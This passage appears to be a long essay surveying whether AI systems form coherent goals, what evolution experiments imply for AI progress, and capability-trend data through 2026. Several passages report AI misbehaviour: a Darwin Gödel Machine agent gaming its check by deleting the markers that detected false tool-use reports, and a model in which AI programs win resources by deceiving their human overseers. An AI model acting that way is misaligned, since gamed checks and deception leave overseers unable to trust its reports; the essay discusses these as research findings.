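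The average was 0.881. An earlier group of students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they made 50 choices and so had more chances to contradict themselves. Someone who puts every point in account X, however expensive it is, scores a perfect 1, so a high score does not mean that the choices were sensible.

So people almost have a utility function for small bets made in a single sitting. The scores don't measure whether anyone's aims in life stay fixed for decades.

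### From people to AI

People reached the Moon with minds that fit a utility function only roughly, and they did not all want the same thing. If human capability could grow that far without one fixed goal inside each person, one could infer that an AI's might too.

The argument has some support from how discoveries happen. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes stresses discernment, his term for the ability to judge whether an idea makes sense and fits with what one already knows. Mathematicians used it to build their subject from scratch, long before computers could check a proof. Discernment requires a fairly stable standard for good ideas, but the purpose of those ideas can change. For example, two engineers can learn the same lesson from an engine explosion even if one works for money and the other dreams of space.

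One reply is that people still pursue goals locally. An engineer designing a fuel pump, for example, had to keep the goal of a working pump for months. This is a good reply to the claim that capability needs no goals at all, but it does not show that the goals must add up to one. A commenter on a blog post about AI coherence observed that people have projects and get better at them, but that these need not all serve a single overarching one. People take up new projects whether or not they fit with the old ones.

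Critics of the Apollo example can also point out that NASA kept the same target and deadline for eight years. Kennedy was dead for most of that time, and two more presidents took office before the landing. Budgets, contracts and schedules kept the target steady as people came and went, so Apollo is poor evidence that a large group can manage a project this hard without a common aim.

Most people who worked on Apollo didn't need to have the Moon landing as their own goal. They needed only to care about their own part and about being paid for it. Much of their knowledge also came from people who had never aimed at the Moon, such as Newton, who worked out the laws of motion. Although Apollo itself seems to have needed a steady target, the centuries of growing knowledge that made it possible apparently didn't.

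### The money pump

Even if capability can start without a fixed goal, it might produce one. The usual argument is the money pump. Suppose the student in Tversky's table holds gamble a and will pay a cent for any swap to a gamble they prefer. They swap a for e, e for d, d for c, c for b, and b for a, which leaves them with the gamble they started with and five cents poorer. A trader could repeat this indefinitely. Choi and colleagues mention this as a reason to treat consistency as a test of good decision-making.

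Applied to AI, the argument is that a stronger agent will notice such losses and remove the inconsistencies that cause them. If it doesn't, others will exploit it, or its developers will replace it with something that wastes less. The agents that remain should therefore look more and more like utility maximisers.

There is some evidence that inconsistency costs people money. In the Dutch experiment, Choi and colleagues found that household wealth was 15% to 19% higher for each standard deviation increase in the consistency of the person managing the finances. The link remained after they allowed for income and education, but it is only a correlation.

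The main objection is that an agent can avoid the money pump without having a utility function. Suppose someone cannot rank a job in London against a job in Paris, and an extra $1,000 a year in London doesn't change that. No set of scores fits these preferences, since Paris would have to score the same as London both with the extra money and without it. A trader might offer to swap London with the extra money for Paris, and then Paris for London without it, leaving the person $1,000 a year worse off. The person can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up. They would then refuse the second swap and lose nothing, while still having no overall ranking.

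After the first swap, this person behaves as if Paris were better than plain London. A defender of the argument can therefore point out that a ranking emerges as the person makes choices. But which ranking emerges depends on the order of the offers, and we could not have used it to predict the first choice.

We also can't infer from the argument what an agent will want. An AI that cared only about finishing its current task within its instructions could be perfectly consistent. We would need further premises to conclude that a consistent agent will have a single ambition that lasts for years.

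### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

Researchers can now look for the predicted trend in language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time, asking each question with the options in both orders.

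They then fitted a utility function with some randomness in it. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0, and both spreads are 0.5, the model should pick x about 92% of the time.

The utility function fit the choices of larger models better. The researchers also checked sets of three outcomes for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would make a quarter of these sets circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. For example,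 GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implicitly valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives.

This looks like the trend the money-pump argument predicts, but critics have questioned what the choices mean. A model that has no preference about which country's citizens to save still has to name one, and faint associations with the names may decide its answer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that added a neutral option, which GPT-4o then chose in every comparison. It cites another in which researchers took an option that had been preferred to an alternative and added more of whatever had made it attractive. Models at every level of capability often failed to prefer the improved option to that same alternative.

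In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the choices of seven smaller models. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. One ranking failed in nearly every case, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete to save a male executive, the executive to save an old woman, and the old woman to save the athlete.

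Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings, each internally consistent, and uses different ones on different occasions. Suppose a model ranks three options ABC a third of the time, BCA a third and CAB a third. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas but about three for jokes.

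The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Chawla and his colleagues' main test assumes the same amount of noise for every item, while Mazeika and colleagues let it vary, so a model could fail Chawla's test and still fit Mazeika's formula. A model with a true circle, like the one with the athlete, fails the test and doesn't fit the formula either. But we can learn little from models of this size about the largest ones, in which circles were rare.

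A ranking may also have no influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven recent models had consistent preferences. One fitted ranking predicted about 94% of the choices not used to fit it. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model ranked high or one it ranked low.

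Judges who couldn't see the prize preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models were able to do better, since judges preferred their work 77% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. Quality fell when the prize was a harmful cause. At least on these tasks, the models did better work when told to make an effort, but not when the prize was an outcome they said they preferred. People would probably behave differently if the prize were something they cared about.

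### Whether stronger models fail consistently

Another way to look for a hidden goal is to study mistakes. An AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake each time, while one without a steady goal should fail in scattered ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by asking models each question at least 30 times and splitting the error in two:

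error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half averages 10, so its bias is zero and its variance is 16. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

This share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, in science questions, programming and safety tests. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors were still less consistent in the longer attempts, although a model may reason for longer because it is already confused.

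Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objected that the paper measures the share of error that comes from variance, which can rise while behaviour becomes steadier. If a weak model has an error of 20, of which 10 is variance, and a strong one has an error of 1, of which 0.9 is variance, the share rises from 50% to 90% even though the variance falls. A rock, which always does the same thing, would count as extremely coherent. In a reply, the paper's side accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for far more capable AI. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle its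 conclusion. Graham and colleagues add that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend in the same data.

In their own test, they looked for outright contradictions by asking each model 175 clear questions, with high stakes or obviously desirable answers, twenty times each. Another model then sorted the replies into incompatible positions. Leading models averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Models that developers had retrained on one narrow bad habit were much less consistent. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was.

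Most of the retrained models were as good at school mathematics as before, so a model can lose a steady identity and keep that skill. But the two least consistent models lost 16 and 20 percentage points. Graham and colleagues warn that their test catches only glaring contradictions, so the leading models' good scores do not prove that those models are coherent.

### Speed and safety without a fixed goal

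Current models do a great deal of work with no sign that one lasting ambition drives it, which makes it harder to argue that fast capability gains must wait for such an ambition to form. The models do need to stay on a task, as the designer of the fuel pump did, and scattered errors could slow them down on long projects. But developers can reduce the scatter by averaging several attempts at a question. Hägele and colleagues found that this divides the variance by the number of attempts, so sixteen attempts leave a sixteenth of it. Averaging works less well for actions in the world, which an agent often cannot undo and retry.

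An AI whose aims changed from one run to the next would probably struggle to carry out a secret plan lasting years, but it could still do enormous damage by accident. In their blog post on the work, Hägele and colleagues imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

Deliberate harm does not require a single lifelong goal either. One commenter on RobertM's critique doubts that capable agents develop a single overarching purpose, but still expects advanced AI to be disastrous. Humans have no such purpose, yet when they want to build where an ant colony lives, the ants' preferences rarely matter. An organisation could also give agents a lasting goal that they lack individually. The American government gave 400,000 people with different motives the same goal for eight years, and someone with a worse goal could do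 the same with AI agents.

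## Evolution in flasks and computers: evolution as a route to general AI

Biologists can't rerun human evolution to see whether intelligence would appear again, or as abruptly, but they can rerun evolution on a small scale, with bacteria in flasks and self-copying programs in computers. These experiments show how selection under a fixed criterion produces new abilities, which matters to anyone hoping to reach general AI by a similar search.

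### Twelve flasks since 1988

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from two nearly identical strains. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh broth containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations, and then run out of glucose. The researchers also regularly freeze samples, which they can revive to compete against later generations. The experiment restarted at 82,000 generations in September 2025 after moving between universities (Barrick 2025, *Return of the coli*).

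Fitness in this experiment means the evolved bacteria's growth rate divided by their ancestor's when the two share a flask. At a fitness of 1.7, the evolved bacteria double 1.7 times while the ancestor doubles once. A typical population reached about that level after 50,000 generations, according to *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017). The gains came in large steps during the first 2,000 generations or so, then slowed.

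Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested whether the rise was coming to an end. Two formulas fitted the earlier data reasonably well, where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

w = (1 + 0.00515t)^0.0950

The first levels off at about 1.70, while the second keeps rising indefinitely but reaches only about 2.25 after a million generations. Between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, the first predicts a gain of 1.3% and the second a gain of 3.9%. In more than 1,100 new competitions, the average gain was 5.1%, and all nine populations that the researchers could test had improved.

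Selection in these flasks has raised one measurable quantity for as long as anyone has tracked it, though more and more slowly. Experimenters keep the environment constant, which rarely happens in nature. Kokko (2021) points out in *The stagnation paradox* that the evolved bacteria's advantage appears only in competition. When they grow alone, they produce fewer but larger cells than the ancestor does.

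Fitness is not guaranteed to rise in a constant environment either. Lenski describes a yeast experiment by Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams in which later types sometimes lost to earlier types that their own predecessors had beaten. Fitness could therefore fall over the long run even though each new type had beaten the one before it. Researchers looked for this pattern among 21 samples from one of the *E. coli* populations and did not find it.

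### A new food after fifteen years

The broth also contains citrate, about twelve molecules for every one of glucose, because laboratories kept using a recipe from 1950. *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, a mutant in one population could. By 33,000 generations, seven or eight months later, its descendants were using all the citrate and dominated the flask. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability to take in citrate with oxygen present by generation 80,000.

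Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why the bacteria took so long to evolve the ability to use citrate. The first mutation copied a stretch of DNA, which put a gene for transporting citrate next to a switch that works when oxygen is present. The cells could then use a small part of the citrate, which gave them an advantage of only about 2%. When the researchers made the same change in the original ancestor, it seemed to help by about 1%, close to the smallest effect their test could detect.

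The first step was therefore probably useful from the start, but mutations that improved growth on glucose helped more and crowded it out. Some later bacteria then changed in ways that made the step harmful. It lowered fitness in 11 of 23 strains from before the breakthrough, and by more than 20% in five of them. It could succeed only after other mutations had removed this harm and growth on glucose was improving more slowly. A 2% advantage was then enough for the new type to survive until further mutations made it much better at using citrate.

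Researchers also restarted evolution from frozen samples. Citrate use rarely evolved again, and only from samples taken at 20,000 generations or later.

This case shows that an ability can appear suddenly even when the standard for selection stays the same. That counts against the simplest version of Christiano's argument, in which a constant reward makes progress smooth. But his forecast concerns the AI field as a whole, and this jump occurred in one of twelve populations. The gain was also narrow, since the bacteria became able to use one new food but gained no general ability to find others. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) reports that bacteria without the new ability lived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations before dying out. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reports apparent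 declines in fitness in some populations of citrate users that researchers evolved for another 2,500 generations.

### Stepping stones in Avida

Computers let researchers control which steps selection rewards. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. Each run began with 3,600 identical programs that could only copy themselves. A program ran faster if it performed any of nine logical operations, from twice as fast for the simplest to 32 times as fast for the hardest.

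The hardest operation, EQU, compares two strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logical instruction available was NAND, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five NANDs, correctly combined with instructions that move data around.

| Operations rewarded | Populations | Evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
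| All but one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

If rewarding the simpler operations made no difference, the chance of all 23 successes falling in the first row and none in the last would be about four in a billion. The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more programs, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million in the first row. EQU might still be able to evolve without those rewards, since a true success rate of 5% would produce no successes in 50 runs about 8% of the time. The middle row shows that no particular simpler operation was essential.

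Arthur uses an example from Richard Dawkins to show why intermediate rewards matter so much. A lock has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. Someone who tries one random combination per second, and learns only whether the whole combination is right, should expect to wait about 10²⁵ years. If each correct letter stays in place, the wait is about ten minutes, even if the letters have to be found in order. Selection does not plan ahead, but it is vastly better than random guessing when partial success brings a reward.

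In 19 of the 23 successful populations, the first program to perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation, but the ability also depended on earlier changes. In the population that the researchers studied most closely, EQU stopped working if they disabled any one of 35 instructions, 22 of which also served simpler operations. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had cut fitness by more than half. It was still necessary, because EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed it.

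For AI, Avida suggests that rewarding useful steps makes a complex ability much easier to reach, but that the ability still appears suddenly. We can't use it to predict how large such jumps will be, because the researchers chose to make a program 32 times as fast for performing EQU.

### Evolving programs with and without a score

People also choose the score in AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. A user supplies a program and an automatic test that scores it. Language models suggest changes to the code, the test scores each new version, and the system uses the promising ones as starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.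 On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, described in a 2025 paper by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, applies evolution to the AI system that writes the code. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus the code that lets it edit files and run tests. The agent rewrites that code to produce a new agent, but the language model stays the same. The system tests each new agent on programming problems and adds it to an archive if it still works. Any agent in the archive can later become a parent. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test made from real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

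The archive mattered because, as in Avida, the line that led to the best agent included versions that scored worse than their parents. A system that kept only the latest version did worse. In a separate test, the researchers tried to evolve an agent that would stop falsely reporting that it had used its tools. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the problem, by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false reports.

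Like evolution, both systems keep a varied population and select from it, but their mutations are far from random. A language model trained on a great deal of code suggests changes that are likely to work. Much of the systems' success therefore comes from that training, so they provide little evidence about what evolution could achieve from scratch.

Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have tried something closer to natural selection, as John (2026) describes in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*. Their agents live on a large grid and need food and water to survive and reproduce, but no score guides their behavior. A small neural network controls each agent. It does not learn during the agent's life, and changes only through random mutations when the agent reproduces.

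Agents with a sense of direction evolved to make long journeys between the water and the food on land. This happened reliably in large worlds, with tens of thousands of agents, but in small ones useful behaviour sometimes appeared and then vanished through bad luck or harmful mutations. Although the agents weren't scored, the researchers still set a standard for selection by deciding what agents needed in order to reproduce. They did not have to specify the journeys. The results are modest next to AlphaEvolve's, and Aaron Walsman, who leads the project, says it isn't meant to provide a new way of engineering AI soon.

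### Does evolution prove that blind search can find intelligence?

None of these experiments has evolved a general intelligence from nothing, but optimists answer that natural evolution did. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that since evolution, a mindless process, produced human intelligence, human engineers should be able to produce intelligence too. They can use any method evolution used, and they can also plan. At worst, they could run a similar search on a sufficiently powerful computer.

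Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that our existence shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but not that it usually does or that another attempt would be likely to succeed. Even if intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion billion, it will still evolve somewhere in a large enough universe, and anyone who asks how likely this was will be living on one of those planets.

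The timing of our evolution is limited evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Suppose a planet stays habitable for five billion years and intelligence requires one improbable step. If that step takes ten billion years on average, intelligence evolves in time on about 39% of such planets, after an average of 2.3 billion years. If the step takes ten trillion years on average, intelligence evolves in time on 0.05% of them, after an average of 2.5 billion years. Observers on a planet where intelligence evolved would see almost the same history in both cases.

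Shulman and Bostrom think some evidence avoids this problem. Octopuses and crows evolved their problem-solving ability on branches of the tree of life that did not lead to us, and we would exist even if they hadn't. This suggests that evolving fairly clever animals is not extremely difficult once nervous systems exist. We can infer less from them about the last stage, since neither branch produced anything like human science.

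The strength of the objection also depends on how observers should reason about their own existence. Two theories might otherwise be equally plausible, one on which intelligence evolves on one planet in a thousand and one on which it evolves on one in a billion. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence leaves them equally plausible, provided that both predict some observers. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour theories that predict more observers, so we should favour the first by a million to one. Philosophers disagree about which assumption is right. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a probabilistic version of the argument survives largely intact.

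### What it would cost to repeat evolution

Even if the search would succeed again, it might take too much computation to run. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the amount in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment performed about 10²⁵ operations (simple calculations, such as additions) per second, mostly in tiny, worm-like animals. Animals have had neurons for around a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which makes the total roughly 10⁴¹ operations.

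Cotra used this figure as a loose upper limit and gave it little weight in the forecast. Shulman and Bostrom's objection suggests that even this limit may be too low. If only one planet in a million gets as far as Earth did, someone who repeated the whole process blindly should expect to need about a million attempts, or 10⁴⁷ operations. Cotra's total also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings.

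Outside estimates put the training of a leading AI model at very roughly 10²⁶ operations, smaller than Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ for evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁵. A company completing one such training run every three months would need about 250 trillion years to match evolution's total. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would take a century for 10⁴¹ operations to become as cheap as 10²⁶ are now.

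These models already do professional work in programming and mathematics, so the total computation evolution used is a very poor guide to how much capable AI needs. But the models built on evolution's results instead of repeating its search, since they learned from text written by people whose brains had evolved and whose knowledge had built up over thousands of generations. Their developers also ran many experiments before the final training run. Even if including those experiments multiplied the computation by a thousand, evolution's total would still be 10¹² times larger.

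Cotra's estimate for learning within a single human lifetime, about 10²⁴ operations, is much closer to what these models needed. This suggests that most of evolution's computation was unnecessary for building capable AI once people had brains and libraries to learn from, although training a model is not the same as a childhood. If AI development can skip nearly all of that computation, it need not repeat evolution's long wait and the leap that followed, so evolution is a weaker guide to how fast AI will improve.

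### AIs that design their successors

AI development could become more like evolution if AI systems start designing their own replacements. Harris models this as a branching tree of programs. Each program proposes successors with certain probabilities, and its fitness is the amount of computing power that people decide to give those successors. Unlike an animal's offspring, a successor may have almost nothing in common with its parent. Fisher's theorem assumes that offspring are as fit as their parents, so it does not guarantee that fitness will rise in this model.

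Fitness may even fall towards zero, for example if each program designs only one kind of successor and each successor is half as fit as the program that designed it. Selection can't prevent this because there is no better line to favour. A very fit program can also be bad at designing successors, in which case its line will eventually lose to others.

Long-run success depends on how fast a whole line of descendants grows. A line whose fitness alternates between 4 and 1 quadruples every two generations, an average factor of 2 per generation. It will outgrow a line with a constant fitness of 1.9, even though in every other generation its programs are less fit than those in the other line. A temporary drop in fitness may therefore be worthwhile, as it was in Avida and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

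Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and can only make more copies of itself.

Suppose the first program has a fitness of 2 and η is 10%. The other 90% of its successors, and all their descendants, are badly designed and have a fitness of 1. Average fitness falls from 2 to 1.1 in one generation. But the locked copies then double every generation, while the rest only maintain their numbers. After five more generations the average is back up to 1.78, and after ten it is 1.99. Without locked copies, the average would have fallen to 1 and stayed there.

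The general proof works the same way. Let a be any level slightly below the maximum f*, but above (1 − η)f*. Each generation, the locked programs with fitness above a grow in number by a factor of more than a. The others together grow by a factor of at most a, because the fittest of them lose a share η of their successors to the locked group. The locked group therefore takes over, and since a can be as close to f* as we like, average fitness approaches f*.

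Giving each program some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself is not enough, because average fitness can still swing up and down forever, as it does in one of Harris's examples. Locking is not enough either if fitness has no upper limit, because each new program may be so fit that its successors, many of them useless, vastly outnumber everything that came before.

The theorem doesn't specify how quickly fitness rises, so it supports neither side in the dispute over sudden gains. It also covers only designs that the first program and its successors can eventually reach. Harris leaves out communication between AIs and the merging of ideas from different lineages, both of which could matter greatly in practice.

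High fitness also doesn't mean that a program is good for people. If people give more computing power to programs that seem useful, a program can gain by being useful or by deceiving them. In a version of the model where usefulness and deception make additive contributions to fitness and evolve independently, selection pushes both to their highest reachable levels. Harris suggests using automatic tests instead of human judgement, so that deceiving people no longer raises a program's fitness. Programs could still cheat the tests, as the agent that removed the markers did.

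## AI systems from 2020 to 2026: testing the predictions of fast gains

AI systems now do part of the work of designing their successors, and several groups measure how quickly those successors improve. Their data provide a test of forecasts based on human evolution and of forecasts made in response to them.

### What each account predicted

In 2022, Soares predicted that some team would build a single AI system that could master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself, without specific training for its most impressive feats. He expected its good behaviour to prove shallow at the same moment. If he was right, a graph of AI ability over time would show a step in many fields at once.

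Christiano expected AI capability to rise fast but without a sudden jump, because developers look for useful changes at every stage. He also forecast a four-year doubling of world output. That would require growth of about 19% a year, and the usual rate is around 3%, so this forecast has not yet been tested.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope predicted no leap like the one humans made, because AI developers have no comparable store of wasted learning that a small change could put to use. Pope allowed that very fast progress could come in two other ways. AIs could contribute to AI research, and progress would speed up sharply around the time they contributed more than people did. They could also seek out new training data that gave them useful skills. Either would bring smaller and less general gains than culture brought to humans.

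Byrnes expects a jump, but for a different reason. He argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building new ideas on those without limit. He thinks Pope's account covers only the first. People and language models pass on far more ideas than other animals do, but the ideas turn into nonsense if nobody weeds out the bad ones.

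In January 2025 Byrnes judged that public models could not keep and build on the ideas they selected. A scientist who spots a mistake drops the belief for good, and the next textbook leaves it out, but a model that spotted one could use the correction only until the conversation ended, unless developers trained on it. An AI with all three ingredients could go arbitrarily far beyond existing human knowledge. Byrnes guessed that the transition to such an AI would be more gradual than a single training run and might take a couple of years.

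### A designer who goes away for 100,000 years

Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev. She works 100,000 years ago, when people already had roughly today's anatomy and intelligence, and she wants them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a brain that learns throughout life, and innate drives. Pain makes them avoid injury, and a liking for sweetness leads them to food. She tests her design in the Africa of that time, adjusts it until people do well, then leaves and returns in 2025.

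Much of what Ev finds surprises her. People take drugs to suppress the hunger she designed, and the drive she gave them to explore the savannah keeps them indoors playing video games. She also designed wasps and trees, but when they surprised her, it was usually because something outside them had changed, such as the climate. Humans changed their own surroundings by inventing things with the brains she had given them.

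The story avoids some of the disputes about natural selection, since Ev has an intention and designs a learning process directly, as programmers do. But it can't show how bad a designer's surprise will be. Ev might be delighted or appalled by people without DNA, and Byrnes points out that she would have chosen the same design in either case.

| In the story | In AI development | Match |
|---|---|---|
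| Ev designs a learning brain and its drives, and experience shapes the adult | Programmers write the training code and rewards, and training shapes the network | Close |
| The drives are crude, such as hunger and pain | Training data include legal judgments, philosophy and millions of accounts of how people felt | Loose |
| Ev tests people in one environment | Developers can test a model in many | Partial |
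| Ev stays away for 100,000 years | Developers can watch, correct, retrain or withdraw a model | Poor |

The second row comes from a reader of Byrnes's essay, who thought it a strong reason for optimism. Byrnes considers the last difference the most important, and accepts that close supervision would change the situation. But people supervise AI closely today partly because it still depends on them. An AI chief executive would be of little use unless it could keep figuring things out in areas nobody had foreseen, and developers cannot test in advance how it will react to ideas it has not yet had.

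The time between checks is also a poor measure of how much an AI does unsupervised. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 years of continuous work by one agent. If a supervisor had checked once a day, the agents would have done about 27 agent-years of work between checks.

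### Measuring ability in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers give a model many tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 27 hours and b is 0.7, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than four hours. A horizon is not the time an AI can work alone, and it mostly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score.

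From 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, reaching about an hour by March 2025. Counting back at that rate gives roughly 13 seconds for mid-2020, when GPT-3 came out. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, with no very large jumps despite much bigger training runs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older seven-month pace.

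They also found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. This figure is not directly comparable with the one hour of March 2025, because the two come from different tasks. Comparing them anyway would imply a doubling every 4.2 months, but some of that apparent growth could come from the change of tasks. For example, if the same model scored 12 hours on an old set and 18 on a new one because the new tasks happened to suit it better, joining the two series would add two months of progress that never took place.

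When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it similarly warned that it could not directly compare growth on the old and new sets over the whole period, because it had not remeasured every model. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR had estimated the rest.

In January, when the leading model's horizon was about five hours, Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, a newer model scored about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) decided in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the forecast but can't vindicate it, because Cotra was predicting results on a different set of tasks.

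METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimate of any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results after allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. The growth rate could still be biased in one way, if METR hired more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

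Everyday work is messier than the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would put real work about 18 months behind the tests if the lag were constant, but Naam also finds that the gap is widening. METR's graph is therefore a poor guide to when AI could run a research project.

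### Steep growth, a bend and a step

An ability that doubles every 3.6 months is growing extremely fast, but its trend can still be steady. A bend is a change in the rate of growth, such as the shortening of the doubling time from seven months to less than four. Soares's forecast requires a step, which is a sudden jump above the trend. If one model had a horizon of an hour and the next, two months later, had a horizon of a thousand hours, that jump would equal about three years of progress at the November pace.

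The data show steep growth and probably a change in the growth rate, but no jump of that size. The rise from about five hours to about twelve, which Cotra did not predict, took two and a half months. That is 1.3 doublings, compared with 0.7 at the November pace. It is a large gain for one release, but the uncertainty in the two measurements could explain it.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten this trend with a record score of 174, up from 169. The five-point gain equals a little over four months of progress at the earlier rate. About a week later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied Fable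 5.2. This fits Christiano's account better than Soares's, because Fable 5.2 was alone in the lead only briefly.

Progress may have been smooth because it depended on buying more computers. One of Byrnes's readers made a similar argument, citing an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computation needed for training rises as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. By that estimate, halving a model's error takes about a million times as much computation. The same reader allowed that better algorithms could overturn the argument, and they have in fact produced much of the progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capability.

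Growth through better algorithms leaves more room for a jump than growth through hardware would. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency rose about sixfold a year. Twelve monthly improvements of 16% would compound to that, but so would eleven months without progress followed by a single sixfold discovery. The record of the past few years looks more like steady improvement, although a yearly average can't rule out jumps.

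### AI research done by AI

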